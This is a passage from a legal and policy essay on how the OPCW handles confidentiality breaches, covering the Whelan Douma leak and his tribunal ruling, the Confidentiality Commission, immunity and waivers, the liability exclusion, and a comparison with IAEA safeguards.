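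In October 2019 Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented documents to a panel in Brussels organised by the Courage Foundation, a group that supports whistleblowers. WikiLeaks published a series of internal documents over the following weeks. Al-Bab considers the Brussels presentation a flagrant breach of confidentiality. Al-Bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019), written before the documents appeared, made nearly the opposite complaint, that Alex had not released his evidence to the public and so outsiders could not check his claims. Both criticisms are reasonable. A whistleblower needs to publish documents to be believed, but each one he publishes makes the breach worse.

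The OPCW had a similar difficulty when it defended its decision, because to show that Whelan's letters contained secrets, it had to confirm that the toxicologists' information was genuine, Highly Protected and missing from the final report. This confirmation establishes that the OPCW left the information out, but not why. Maté presents it as an admission that the OPCW buried evidence. A firm might face the same choice after a leak, since if it proves that a stolen process is authentic, its competitors also learn that the process is worth copying.

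An official with security clearance who did not answer to the Director-General could have heard both men's complaints without any of the material leaving the OPCW. Henderson went to the Office of Internal Oversight, but it reports its findings on staff misconduct to the Director-General.

### The Tribunal's ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. The tribunal ruled in his favour around November 2025. The decision attracted little attention until he wrote about it in April 2026.

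The Tribunal awarded Whelan 20,000 euros in moral damages, which compensate for harm such as distress or injury to reputation. Al-Bab reports that he had first asked for 350,000. *Whistleblower Vindicated*, Almassian's short note to a podcast sympathetic to Whelan, adds that the OPCW had to pay 2,000 euros in costs and that the Tribunal set aside disciplinary decisions from 2020 and 2022. According to Almassian, the OPCW had punished Whelan without properly informing him of the charges or giving him due process.

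Writers on both sides agree that the Tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma. They also describe the ruling as procedural, which is different from finding that Whelan had kept the confidentiality rules. Whelan regards the ruling as vindication, and it does remove his punishment. Its effect on the inquiry's report is less clear. Al-Bab understood that the Tribunal wanted the OPCW to withdraw the report as well, but found it still on the OPCW's website in 2026.

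The Tribunal does not always side with people who say they were punished for speaking out. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticises a ruling in a case against the World Health Organization, in which the Tribunal treated a senior official's allegedly defamatory remarks as personal rather than as retaliation by the organisation. Whelan may have been lucky that the OPCW made a procedural mistake.

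### Who received money

The only payment recorded in accounts of the case went to Whelan, an inspector accused of a breach, because the OPCW had mishandled the disciplinary process. He could claim it because he had been an employee, whereas a firm whose secrets had leaked could not have claimed in the same way. The award was unrelated to the value of the information, and the OPCW might have owed nothing if it had followed its own procedure correctly.

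The inquiry's report does not mention a waiver of immunity, a prosecution or a payment to anyone whose information the inspectors disclosed. Whelan, Maté, Al-Bab and Almassian do not mention any of these in their accounts of the ruling either. This is not very surprising, since the evidence about the cylinders had great political importance but no obvious commercial owner. The Douma case therefore does not show what the OPCW would do for a company if inspectors disclosed its valuable process.

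Whelan was himself the subject of a leak in November 2020, when somebody gave Bellingcat a draft reply from Arias to his complaints. Bellingcat published the draft and named Whelan, whose name the OPCW had kept out of its report. The Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation* says that Arias never sent the letter and that whoever leaked it wanted to discredit Whelan. The accounts of the Tribunal's award connect the 20,000 euros to the disciplinary procedure, not to this disclosure.

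## The Confidentiality Commission

Whelan could take the OPCW to a tribunal because he had worked there. A government unhappy with how the OPCW handled a leak has to go instead to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality (the Confidentiality Commission). Paragraph 23 of the Confidentiality Annex provides for this body, which answers to the Conference.

### The members

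Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, each State Party may nominate one of its citizens to the Commission. The governments of each region choose their four members from these nominees, so the 20 members all come from different countries. The Conference appoints them for two years, and they can serve three terms in a row. The Policy asks for experience in fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, military or data security, and international law.

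Members sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They may not take instructions from the Secretariat, hold another post in the OPCW or have a financial interest linked to it. They must, however, follow any mandate from the Conference.

The Commission also has a registry outside the OPCW to receive claims, send them to the other side and keep the records. In the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), the members warned that giving this work to the Secretariat's lawyers could look like a conflict of interest when the OPCW was a party. They recommended the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that helps states and international organisations settle disputes, and the Conference agreed. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, by the OPCW's deputy head (Melono, 2024), dates the registry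 agreement to 1998.

### Which disputes it can hear

A dispute can reach the Commission in three ways:

- If a breach involves both a State Party and the OPCW, either the government or the Director-General can start a case.
- The Conference can send the Commission other disputes about confidentiality. In 1997 it authorised the Executive Council to do this on its behalf, so that a dispute would not have to wait for the Conference's yearly session.
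- Two States Parties that are in dispute with each other can choose the Commission to resolve it.

### A claim against the OPCW

Suppose the Director-General has concluded that an inspector sold the thiodiglycol plant's customer list. The list is Highly Protected, so nobody should copy it without the recorded consent of a second, senior member of staff, and every copy should have a number. The British government believes the Secretariat made the sale easy by ignoring these rules. The OPCW denies ignoring them. Britain first tries consultations, as the Policy requires. They fail, and on 1 March Britain files a claim with the registry.

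The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) require the claim to describe the alleged failure, assess any damage and name the remedy Britain wants. Britain puts the owner's loss at 20 million euros and asks the OPCW to pay it. Under the procedures, the registry sends the claim to the OPCW, which has 30 days to reply. Meanwhile, the Chair forwards it to all the members and recommends a timetable and a mediator. The recommendation stands unless at least 11 members object.

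If the OPCW replies on 31 March, the Chair must offer mediation by 21 April. The Policy suggests a committee of five members, one from each region, although the two sides can ask for something different. The committee proposes how the talks should work. If both sides accept the proposal on 1 May, the committee must bring them together by 16 May.

The mediators try to find out what each side needs and which terms might satisfy both. Britain wants money for the plant's owner, while the OPCW may care most about avoiding a precedent. The two sides might settle on stricter copying rules, an outside audit and a goodwill payment. The Commission's rules do not forbid such a payment. But a settlement must be consistent with the treaty, and a cautious OPCW lawyer might object that a payment circumvents the liability exclusion.

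If the two sides sign an agreement, they have 20 days to send it to the Commission. The Commission checks that both have agreed and certifies the text, and the registry keeps the original. The procedures have no step for enforcing the agreement.

If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts. It can also set up a conciliation panel if both sides want one. The panel has five members, and each side may nominate one. The panel can recommend specific terms and has to explain the arguments for them.

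At this stage, the Commission can appoint experts, require the parties to produce documents, and order measures to protect evidence at an inspection site. It can also require the Director-General to open an investigation or look into further points. This partly offsets his power to close a case at the preliminary review, although he would also run the new investigation.

The Commission has 30 days from the end of the hearing to issue its final report, which must cover whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, how much damage the breach did and what the remedy should be. For example, the Commission could find that the Secretariat was careless, that the loss was 20 million euros and that the OPCW should pay all of it. It would set the OPCW a deadline for replying to the recommendation. The OPCW could refuse, and the Commission could then refer the matter to the Conference.

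Even after a refusal, Britain would have a final report that it could probably share with the owner more easily than the Director-General's full report. The final report must not contain confidential information, which goes into a classified annex. A finding on the amount of damage might help the owner in a lawsuit against the rival firm.

### When another state leaks the data

The leak might come from a government rather than an inspector. The OPCW passes declarations to other States Parties, and an official in a foreign trade ministry could give the British plant's figures to a chemical company in his own country. The treaty obliges states to keep such information confidential and to use it only in connection with their treaty rights and duties. If the Director-General traces the leak to the ministry, the OPCW can treat it as a breach by the state.

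A leak could be hard to trace. For Protected and Highly Protected information, the OPCW should record how many copies it sent out and who received them. If 60 governments had requested the declaration, the Director-General would need each to name the people who saw it, and would depend on the guilty government to answer honestly.

Britain and the other state could agree to take their dispute to the Commission. This is the only kind of case for which the Policy provides binding arbitration. Five Commission members would hear it, again with one nominated by each side. Both states have to consent explicitly. A government that helped its own industry would have little reason to consent, though one that believed itself innocent might do so to clear its name.

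Without that consent, Britain could ask the Director-General to bring a case on behalf of the OPCW, or ask the Executive Council to send the dispute to the Commission. Either route would end in a non-binding report if the two sides did not settle.

One large advantage of arbitration is that Britain could seek money from a state that leaked information, since a claimant has to name the remedy it wants, and the other state would have agreed in advance to accept the result. The liability exclusion would not protect that state, because it covers the OPCW for leaks by its staff. Any award would go to Britain, as the party to the case, and the plant's owner would have to hope that the government passed the money on.

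### What the Commission cannot do

A firm cannot bring a claim. The procedures allow the Commission, at its discretion, to invite written or oral submissions from a third party with a substantial interest, which probably includes the plant's owner. The owner could then explain what the customer list was worth, but would not become a party entitled to seek a remedy.

The Commission cannot bind the OPCW against its will either. The procedures name a set of arbitration rules for disputes between a state and an international organisation, which suggests that the OPCW could be a party to an arbitration, but the Policy provides for binding arbitration only between two States Parties. The Policy should probably prevail, because the Conference approved the procedures to implement it. Even if it did not, arbitration would require the OPCW's consent.

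The Commission also cannot order the OPCW to pay anyone. It can estimate the amount of damage and recommend payment, but the OPCW decides whether to accept the recommendation.

The Commission's members asked at their first meeting who should pay for proceedings. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997) left the question open, and the Conference passed it to the Executive Council. Since at least 2013, the procedures have required the parties to pay the costs under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules. Britain could therefore spend public money on a case and receive a recommendation that the OPCW ignores. Its contributions to the OPCW's budget would also help to fund the other side.

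### The amendments

The Conference amended the procedures in 2004, 2013 and 2022, and none of the changes gave the Commission more power over the OPCW. The 2013 text incorporates the earlier changes without marking them. Apart from the rule on costs, it differs from the 1997 version mainly in administrative details. Members' terms now start on 1 May. The quorum is still 14, but 12 members are enough for a regular annual meeting if all five regions are represented.

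The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only update cross-references to match the 2017 version of the Policy. The rule on mediation, for example, had cited paragraphs that in the 2017 version dealt with waiver of immunity and national measures. The correction took five years, and a busier commission would probably have noticed the errors sooner.

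The Policy and the procedures are still inconsistent on voting when members cannot reach consensus. The Policy requires a two-thirds majority of the whole Commission, which is 14 votes. The procedures require two-thirds of the members present and voting, which could be as few as ten votes if 14 members take part. A government that lost by 11 votes to three would have good grounds for arguing that the vote fell short of the majority the Policy requires.

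### A record of rehearsals

The Commission had never handled a dispute by May 2016, when the OPCW stated after the Commission's eighteenth meeting that nobody had called on it since 1997. Later statements are less explicit. The OPCW (2018) described the Commission as well equipped to act "if called upon", and Melono used the same phrase in 2024. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 records that year's meeting without mentioning a dispute.

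The Commission's annual reports should show whether it has had any cases, since they must cover the disputes it considered and their outcomes. But the document list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page includes only the reports of the 1997 and 1998 meetings. The Commission therefore clearly had no cases before mid-2016, and it has likely had none since.

At their annual meeting, the Commission's members elect a Chair, a post that rotates among the regions, and usually practise by working through an invented dispute. The Conference decided in 1997 that the OPCW's budget should cover up to three days of training a year. In 2016 the members rehearsed disputes between two states and between a state and the Secretariat. The 2018 meeting lasted two days and included another simulated case and a review of the procedures.

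The meeting of 15 to 17 May 2024 was more ambitious, with a mock case that covered both conciliation and arbitration. Staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration helped with it for the first time, 26 years after the registry agreement, even though the registry would handle the papers from the first day of a real case. The members were also due to receive a briefing on what the agreement covers.

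These rehearsals are worth having because members must step down after six consecutive years and nobody has a real case to learn from. They should help members find gaps in the rules, but they are less useful for predicting whether a real government would accept mediation or how much it would reveal about a secret that had just leaked.

### Why nobody seems to have used it

The simplest explanation is that serious breaches are rare. Only two of the breaches the OPCW counted between 2020 and 2024 were in the highest impact band, and most of the others probably did too little harm to justify an international claim. However, the figures cover only five years and exclude breaches the OPCW didn't know about, and a firm that loses customers to a rival may never suspect that an inspector leaked its secrets.

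The two worst breaches are a problem for this explanation. If either seriously harmed a State Party, that state had reason to complain, yet there is no public sign that it went to the Commission.

Governments may have settled their complaints quietly. The Policy encourages this by requiring a dissatisfied state to try consultations before it asks for the Commission. An apology or a promise of better procedures could easily leave no public trace. Secret compensation seems less likely, because a large payment would have to come out of a budget that governments approve and auditors check.

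A government might also be reluctant to reveal what it had lost, because the Chair has to forward the claim to all 20 members, even if only five of them will mediate. The members sign secrecy agreements and the hearings are private, but a defence ministry that has just lost a secret may still not want to describe it to citizens of 19 other countries. A government would probably worry less about disclosing a customer list, which matters mainly to a few competing firms.

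Syria was willing to complain to the Secretariat after the Douma leak, so reluctance does not explain why it did not file a claim with the Commission. It might have been able to file one, but a private procedure ending in a non-binding report had little to offer a government that wanted to discredit the OPCW in public.

The Commission's weak powers could deter other governments too. A state would have to pay its share of the costs, disclose sensitive facts and then rely on the OPCW to accept the result. Arbitration between two states is binding, but apparently no state has used that either. This is poor evidence that weak powers do not matter, since a state accused of leaking can refuse to take part in arbitration.

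The exclusion of firms probably matters as well, because the owner of a stolen process has the clearest financial reason to bring a case.

The published figures suggest that serious breaches are rare, which may be enough to explain most of the Commission's disuse. They cannot distinguish between the other explanations, because they would show a breach and no case whether a government settled quietly, feared exposure or thought a claim pointless. The OPCW could narrow down the explanations without naming anyone if it published, for each serious breach, whether a State Party suffered harm, whether that state accepted the Director-General's report and whether the two sides settled.

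## Why the OPCW and its staff are hard to sue

The Confidentiality Commission can only recommend that the OPCW pay, so the owner of the thiodiglycol plant might prefer to sue in an ordinary court. Immunity and the liability exclusion in the Confidentiality Annex each make that difficult.

Both the OPCW and its inspectors have immunity, but the exclusion of liability covers only the OPCW. The OPCW could therefore waive its immunity and still owe nothing, while an inspector who loses immunity could be liable for the whole loss.

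### Where the OPCW's immunity comes from

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW, in the territory of every State Party, whatever immunity it needs to carry out its functions. Staff get the immunity they need to work independently. These standards are vague, and Article VIII leaves the details to agreements between the OPCW and individual states. At its first session, the Conference looked into a single agreement for all members but could not reach consensus. In *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición*, Dojas, a former legal adviser to the OPCW, counted 51 bilateral agreements by August 2015, of which 35 were in force. The treaty had 191 parties at the time.

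The OPCW's model for these agreements gives it immunity from every kind of jurisdiction unless it expressly waives that immunity. The OPCW accepted slightly less in its headquarters agreement with the Netherlands (OPCW, 1997), which gives it immunity for official activities, with two exceptions. Dutch courts can hear civil claims over vehicle accidents, if insurance does not cover the damage, and over death or personal injury that the OPCW or its officials cause in the Netherlands. A Dutch factory may therefore be able to sue if an OPCW van damages its gate, but not if the OPCW loses its customer list, even though the list is probably worth far more.

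A claimant who wins in court may still be unable to collect the money, because the headquarters agreement separately protects the OPCW's property from seizure and a waiver of immunity never extends to enforcement. Dojas describes Resodikromo, a Dutch case in which a claimant had won a judgment against the OPCW in an employment dispute. A district judge remarked that the OPCW had not made clear why it claimed immunity in a dispute about Dutch employment law, with no diplomatic interests involved. But in 2007 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that the claimant could not enforce the judgment against OPCW property, because the Dutch state's interest in keeping its international obligations outweighed the claimant's interest in being paid.

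### What protects an inspector

Inspectors get their widest protection from the Verification Annex, which applies in every State Party with or without a bilateral agreement. They have the same immunity as diplomats from when they arrive in the inspected country until they leave. British police could not arrest an inspector even if they caught him photographing a company's customer list to give to a rival. After leaving Britain, he would keep immunity there only for acts he performed as part of his official functions.

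The headquarters agreement similarly provides that an official's immunity for official words and acts continues after he leaves the OPCW. While he works there, his immunity also depends on his grade. Officials graded P-5 and above, the senior professional grades, have diplomatic immunity in the Netherlands. Those graded P-4 and below can be prosecuted for acts outside the course of their duties.

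A prosecutor could argue that selling a customer list is not an official act, because the inspector obtained it on duty but sold it for his own gain. This argument seems good, and if it is right, a former inspector would have no immunity to waive. However, paragraph 20 of the Confidentiality Annex allows the Director-General to waive immunity for serious breaches, which makes little sense unless the negotiators expected immunity to cover some of them. They may have been thinking of serving staff with diplomatic status, or of borderline cases such as an inspector who reveals too much at an official meeting. A careful prosecutor would ask for a waiver anyway, since the defence would certainly raise immunity.

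### The conditions for a waiver

Under the OPCW's Policy, the Director-General can consider a waiver only if the breach is serious, he has established who was responsible, and somebody has suffered damage. The condition about damage could rule out a waiver even for a deliberate breach. For example, if the inspector hands the customer list to an undercover police officer, the owner has lost nothing.

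Dojas lists several kinds of misconduct that the Director-General could treat as serious. One is keeping records of information that an inspector came across by chance and that is unrelated to checking compliance. An inspector could do that for years without harming anyone, so this too might fail the test of damage.

The headquarters agreement has a different test for waiving immunity, which does not mention damage. The Director-General has a duty to waive immunity when it would impede the course of justice and he can waive it without prejudice to the OPCW's interests. A Dutch prosecutor could rely on this duty in the undercover case. The duty is not very strict, since the Director-General judges what the OPCW's interests are. If he is the suspect, the Executive Council decides whether to waive his immunity.

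The Dutch government has one way to challenge a refusal. If it thinks an official has abused his immunity and consultations with the Director-General fail, three arbitrators make a binding decision. Dojas describes a similar procedure in the model agreement for other states. Britain might therefore get a binding ruling on whether an inspector abused his immunity, although it can get only a recommendation on whether the OPCW should pay for the leak.

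Before waiving immunity, the Director-General should hold confidential consultations about which country's courts could take the case. The inspector can then appeal against the waiver, and Dojas understands the rules to mean that internal appeals must finish first. This could take years. Whelan won his 20,000 euros about five years after the OPCW first disciplined him. If a prosecutor had to wait that long, witnesses' memories would have faded and, in some countries, the time limit for prosecution would have expired.

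### After a waiver

Suppose the inspector is a Brazilian who read the customer list in England, copied it in The Hague and sold it in Singapore. Four countries are connected to the case, and the Policy does not rank them. It provides that proceedings should begin at the request of the Director-General or an affected State Party, but each government decides case by case whether its own law applies. All four might want the case, or each might prefer to leave it to the others.

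The Policy also does not define a crime, so a prosecutor has to find one in national law, such as theft of trade secrets, bribery or unlawful disclosure of official information. Britain's offence under the Chemical Weapons Act covers disclosures in the UK, so it may not cover a sale in Singapore. Dutch law might cover the copying, and Brazilian law might cover crimes by Brazilians abroad, but the treaty does not guarantee either.

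The owner could also sue the inspector, and the secrecy agreement helps a little. Each staff member acknowledges in it that a breach may lead to a waiver of immunity, and then to prosecution or liability for damages. But the agreement is between the staff member and the Secretariat, so the owner would probably still need a claim under national law, for example for misuse of a trade secret.

The inspector might also move to a country outside the treaty, where the Director-General can only encourage the government to act. But Article VIII binds only States Parties, so that government may not need a waiver to prosecute, and immunity would probably be less of an obstacle there than in Britain.

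### What the liability exclusion covers

Paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex excludes the organisation's liability for every "breach of confidentiality committed by members of the Technical Secretariat". The paragraph has no exception for gross negligence or large losses, but it covers only breaches by the Secretariat's members.

If an inspector sells the list, the exclusion plainly applies. The owner might try to avoid it by blaming the Secretariat's poor supervision rather than the sale itself. This is unlikely to work, because almost any leak by an employee is also a failure of supervision. If that argument succeeded, the exclusion would protect the OPCW from very little.

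The exclusion probably also applies if an inspector leaves a laptop on a train and a stranger reads the files, because an accidental disclosure is still a breach under the Policy, even if "committed" is an odd word for an accident. If nobody reads the files, there is no loss to compensate.

The answer is less certain if a contractor loses the laptop. The Policy counts consultants and other contracted personnel as "staff members", but Dojas says the OPCW treats consultants as experts, not officials, under the headquarters agreement. A claimant could argue that a consultant is not a member of the Secretariat. The OPCW's standard contract for suppliers makes the contractor liable for breaches of confidentiality in proportion to the damage. The OPCW might therefore recover money from a contractor that lost the list without owing the list's owner anything.

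If criminals break into the OPCW's network through a security hole that the Secretariat knew about, the exclusion probably does not apply, because the criminals who made the disclosure are not members of the Secretariat. The OPCW could reply that the leak was still a breach by its staff, since the break-in succeeded only because they had neglected their duties. The wording does not support this reply, because the negotiators could have ended the sentence at the word "confidentiality" if they had wanted to exclude liability for every leak.

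### A claim for the break-in

Paragraph 22 does not create a right to compensation in the cases it leaves out, so Britain would have to rely on the general law on the responsibility of international organisations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on the subject in June 2011. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) reproduces them. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles that December, but they are not a treaty, and a tribunal could decline to follow them.

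Under the articles, an organisation is responsible for an act or omission that counts as its own conduct and breaches one of its international obligations. The OPCW's failure to repair the security hole counts as its conduct, though the break-in does not, because the people responsible for the network were carrying out the OPCW's functions.

Article VIII requires the OPCW to "take every precaution to protect the confidentiality" of what it learns. The Commission's articles cover duties like this one, which an organisation owes its members under its own rules. The OPCW would argue that no network is perfectly secure and that a duty to take precautions is not a promise to prevent every breach. That defence would be good if nobody could have foreseen the attack, but weak if the attackers used a flaw the OPCW had known about for months. The articles also excuse an organisation when an unforeseen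 event beyond its control makes its duty impossible to perform, but not if its own conduct helped cause the situation.

If the OPCW is responsible, it must make full reparation. Under the articles, this includes compensation for any loss that can be valued in money, and for any lost profits the claimant can prove. If the owner lost customers worth 20 million euros in profit, Britain could claim that sum. The amount would fall if Britain or the owner had contributed to the loss, for instance by sending the list to The Hague without marking it as confidential.

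An earlier United Nations draft of the articles, with commentary, says a state can claim if the organisation breached a duty owed to it individually, or a duty owed to a group of states where the breach specially affects it. Britain should qualify on at least the second ground, because the leaked information came from a British plant.

The same reasoning does not support a claim for the inspector's sale of the list. An organisation normally cannot use its own rules to justify not paying. But the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) makes an exception for an organisation's relations with its members, where special rules can displace the general ones. Paragraph 22 is such a rule, and Britain agreed to it by joining the treaty.

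A country outside the treaty, such as Egypt, could object that paragraph 22 does not bind it if the list named a customer there. It would still have trouble making a claim, because the OPCW promised confidentiality to the States Parties.

The lawyer Alain Pellet objects more generally that the articles differ little from the Commission's rules for states, although organisations are not states. His objection seems particularly relevant to compensation. A state that owes full reparation can raise taxes or borrow, whereas the OPCW depends on what its members agree to contribute.

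Britain would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice hears cases between states, so Britain could not sue the OPCW there. The Conference or the Executive Council could ask the court for an advisory opinion, but would need the UN General Assembly's authorisation. Otherwise Britain would have to return to the Confidentiality Commission, where it would have no means of enforcing its claim, even though the claim is legally reasonable.

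### What diplomatic protection adds

The Commission's articles mainly concern duties that an organisation owes to states and other organisations. They do not settle whether a firm can have rights of its own, so diplomatic protection is the obvious way for the owner to use the articles.

Having Britain take up the owner's claim could help after the break-in, because Britain has a plausible claim of its own and could include the owner's loss in it. It would not help much if an inspector sold the list. A government does not get a better claim by taking up a firm's, so the same exclusion would apply to Britain as to the owner.

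Even when a claim is strong, the government decides whether to bring it, when to settle and for how much. It might accept an apology and better security instead of money. Under the Commission's articles, an apology is a proper remedy for harm that money cannot repair, but it would not make up for lost customers.

The owner could not easily sue the Netherlands either. Under the headquarters agreement, the Dutch government takes on no extra responsibility for the OPCW's acts merely because the organisation is based in The Hague.

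### The Jam ruling in the United States

American courts have recently become more willing to hear cases against international organisations. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, helped finance a coal-fired power plant in India. People living near the plant sued the corporation in the United States.

According to Justia's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a 1945 American law gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments, which was almost absolute at the time. American law has since allowed suits against foreign governments in some cases, including those over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The International Finance Corporation claimed the immunity of 1945, while the people suing it argued that the current version applied.

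In February 2019, the Supreme Court chose the current version by seven votes to one and sent the case back to the lower courts (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). The decision concerned immunity and left open whether the corporation owed anybody money. Perkins and Pei (2019) write in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that the decision overturned decades of precedent.

The ruling affects the OPCW because President Clinton brought it under the 1945 law in June 1997. But the ruling would probably do little to help a chemical company if American inspection data leaked. Unlike lending money, checking whether a state keeps a disarmament treaty is hardly a commercial activity. Clinton's order also preserved any wider immunity that the OPCW has under the Convention. If an inspector had leaked the data, a court that rejected the OPCW's immunity would still have to consider the liability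 exclusion.

### Why staff have a tribunal and outsiders do not

The reasoning behind staff tribunals such as the one Whelan used goes back to a 1954 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which Dojas quotes. The United Nations had immunity in national courts, and the International Court thought that leaving the UN's staff without any judicial remedy would hardly be consistent with the organization's aims of freedom and justice.

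The same point about justice applies to a firm that loses a trade secret, but its case differs in practice from a staff member's employment claim. International staff are supposed to be independent of their governments, so they cannot reasonably depend on those governments to fight their employment disputes, whereas a firm is expected to turn to its government for help. Employment claims are also fairly predictable, because the employer knows how many staff it has and what they earn, while the OPCW cannot know what every secret in its files is worth.

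Suppliers can also take disputes to arbitration. The OPCW's standard contract includes an arbitration clause because few firms would sell to a customer if they couldn't enforce the contract. The plant's owner, by contrast, never had a chance to negotiate terms.

The headquarters agreement may help the owner, because it requires the OPCW to provide "appropriate methods of settlement" for private-law disputes to which it is a party. It requires the same for disputes involving an official whose immunity the OPCW has not waived, as does the model bilateral agreement. The existing methods that Dojas lists are for staff, contractors, states and other organisations, not for firms that have no contract with the OPCW.

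A settlement procedure for claims against the OPCW would not help with a leak by staff, because an arbitrator would have to apply paragraph 22. A claim against the inspector is more promising, since paragraph 22 does not protect him. If the Director-General refused to waive the inspector's immunity, the owner's government could argue that the OPCW had to provide another forum for the claim. The inspector might not be able to pay much, but the owner would at least get a decision.

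Some European courts, drawing on the European Court of Human Rights case Waite and Kennedy, have also been reluctant to accept an organisation's immunity when the claimant has no reasonable alternative. Dojas thinks it possible but unlikely that a court would restrict the OPCW's immunity on this ground. He cites a 2012 decision in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre, who had sued the UN and the Netherlands. A chemical company suing the OPCW over a stolen customer list is unlikely to fare better.

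### How states put compensation aside

Negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Convention in September 1992, and it opened for signature in January 1993. Governments then set up a Preparatory Commission to write detailed rules before the treaty took effect. The Commission's expert group on confidentiality could not change paragraph 22, but it could have proposed that someone other than the OPCW, such as its member states, pay compensation.

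The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) records what happened. The group met several times between April and June 1995 under Antony Taubman of Australia. It had five tasks:

- to discuss which states might exercise jurisdiction after a waiver, including cases where several could do so;
- to discuss any further proposals on applying national law to other people and companies that breached confidentiality;
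- to discuss any further proposals on compensation for losses;
- to discuss rules for the Confidentiality Commission;
- to finish the draft Policy on Confidentiality.

Nobody had made a further proposal on compensation or on applying national law to other people. Because time was short, the group concentrated on the remaining tasks. It discussed compensation in general terms and agreed that the Secretariat and governments needed to study the subject before the experts returned to it.

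The experts noted that approving the draft Policy would not make compensation or the two questions of jurisdiction any less important or urgent, and they agreed to take up all three at their next scheduled meeting. They also wanted the Preparatory Commission to encourage governments and the Secretariat to keep studying compensation.

The Policy moved ahead without the results of that study. The Preparatory Commission adopted the draft in July 1995 and began applying it to its own work. In December it corrected a clerical error by changing one "should" to "shall". In April 1997 it recommended the Policy to the Conference, which adopted it in May, soon after the treaty took effect.

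The adopted Policy leaves compensation to states, in nearly the same words the experts had used in 1995 to describe an unfinished draft. The revisions of 2005 and 2017 kept those words, so the temporary gap became permanent. The Policy goes slightly further on jurisdiction after immunity is waived, allowing the Conference to consider an arrangement for responding consistently to serious breaches by staff, but the 2017 version still treats this as a future possibility.

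The experts' report does not explain why no government made a proposal. The most likely reason is that, with the OPCW excluded, governments would probably have had to pay for any scheme themselves. A government with a large chemical industry might have wanted compensation for its own firms, but it would also have had to help pay for leaks that harmed firms in other countries.

### Is the exclusion justified?

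The best argument for the exclusion is probably that the OPCW has little money. Its annual budget is under 100 million euros, so a single award of 20 million would take more than a fifth of it. The OPCW would have to cut inspections or ask its members for more money, including the state whose firm had suffered the loss. If it asked them, British taxpayers would pay part of the compensation for the British plant.

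States also had reason to fear unlimited compensation claims. The value of a production process can depend on years of future sales, and one theft from the OPCW's archive could harm hundreds of firms. This is a good reason to limit the compensation for each leak, but not to refuse it. With a limit of 5 million euros, the owner of a process would still bear most of its loss, but the OPCW could plan for the cost or perhaps insure against it.

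Supporters of the exclusion can also argue that it protects the Secretariat's independence, but this argument justifies immunity better than it justifies the exclusion. A government that disliked an inspection report might bring claims over supposed leaks to pressure the Secretariat or to see its files. But immunity already keeps such claims out of national courts, and the treaty could have sent them to a tribunal with strict secrecy rules.

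One argument against the exclusion is that it weakens the incentive to prevent leaks. The OPCW and its members pay for better locks, training and software, but firms bear much of the loss if the protection fails. A finance committee looking for savings may find security easy to cut. But the OPCW also needs firms and governments to trust it, which probably matters more to the Director-General than the possibility of paying compensation would. However, a leak damages trust only if people learn of it, and many leaks may never come to light.

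The exclusion is also unfair to the owner, who had to admit the inspectors, could not choose them and had no control over the files in The Hague. The unfairness is more obvious because the OPCW can try to recover its own losses from a careless inspector, even by suing him in a national court, while the owner of the customer list needs a waiver before it can sue him. Dojas cites a staff rule under which staff may have to repay losses they cause the OPCW through negligence or by breaking its rules.

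States could have kept the exclusion and still protected firms by agreeing that each government would compensate its own industry or that all members would contribute to a fund. The Policy allows for such agreements between the OPCW and its members. Without one, whether a plant's owner is compensated depends largely on the law of the country where the plant is located.

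## Nuclear safeguards and the draft biological weapons protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons, a system called safeguards. Its standard agreement has no liability exclusion like the OPCW's, so a government remains free to claim compensation from the agency under international law. Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol on biological weapons that would have created a body much like the OPCW. By 2000, the draft's confidentiality text had no liability exclusion either.

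### What the IAEA has to keep secret

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The staff regulations extend this duty beyond the end of employment and forbid staff to use the information for private advantage. Iran relied on both rules in a letter of complaint, which the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces. The safeguards rules of 1965, included in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already contained a duty to protect commercial secrets.

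States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement. The IAEA negotiates these agreements from INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s. Under the model, the IAEA must "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may give specific information only to its 35-country Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. It may publish a summary only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The OPCW, by contrast, routinely sends declarations to all its members.

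A hypothetical South Korean reactor fuel factory has a secret method of baking uranium into pellets. The government can ask IAEA inspectors to study sensitive drawings at the factory instead of taking copies to Vienna. It can also ask the agency to draw a boundary around the baking step, so that inspectors measure the uranium that goes in and the pellets that come out and need not watch the process in between.

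### The rules on breaches

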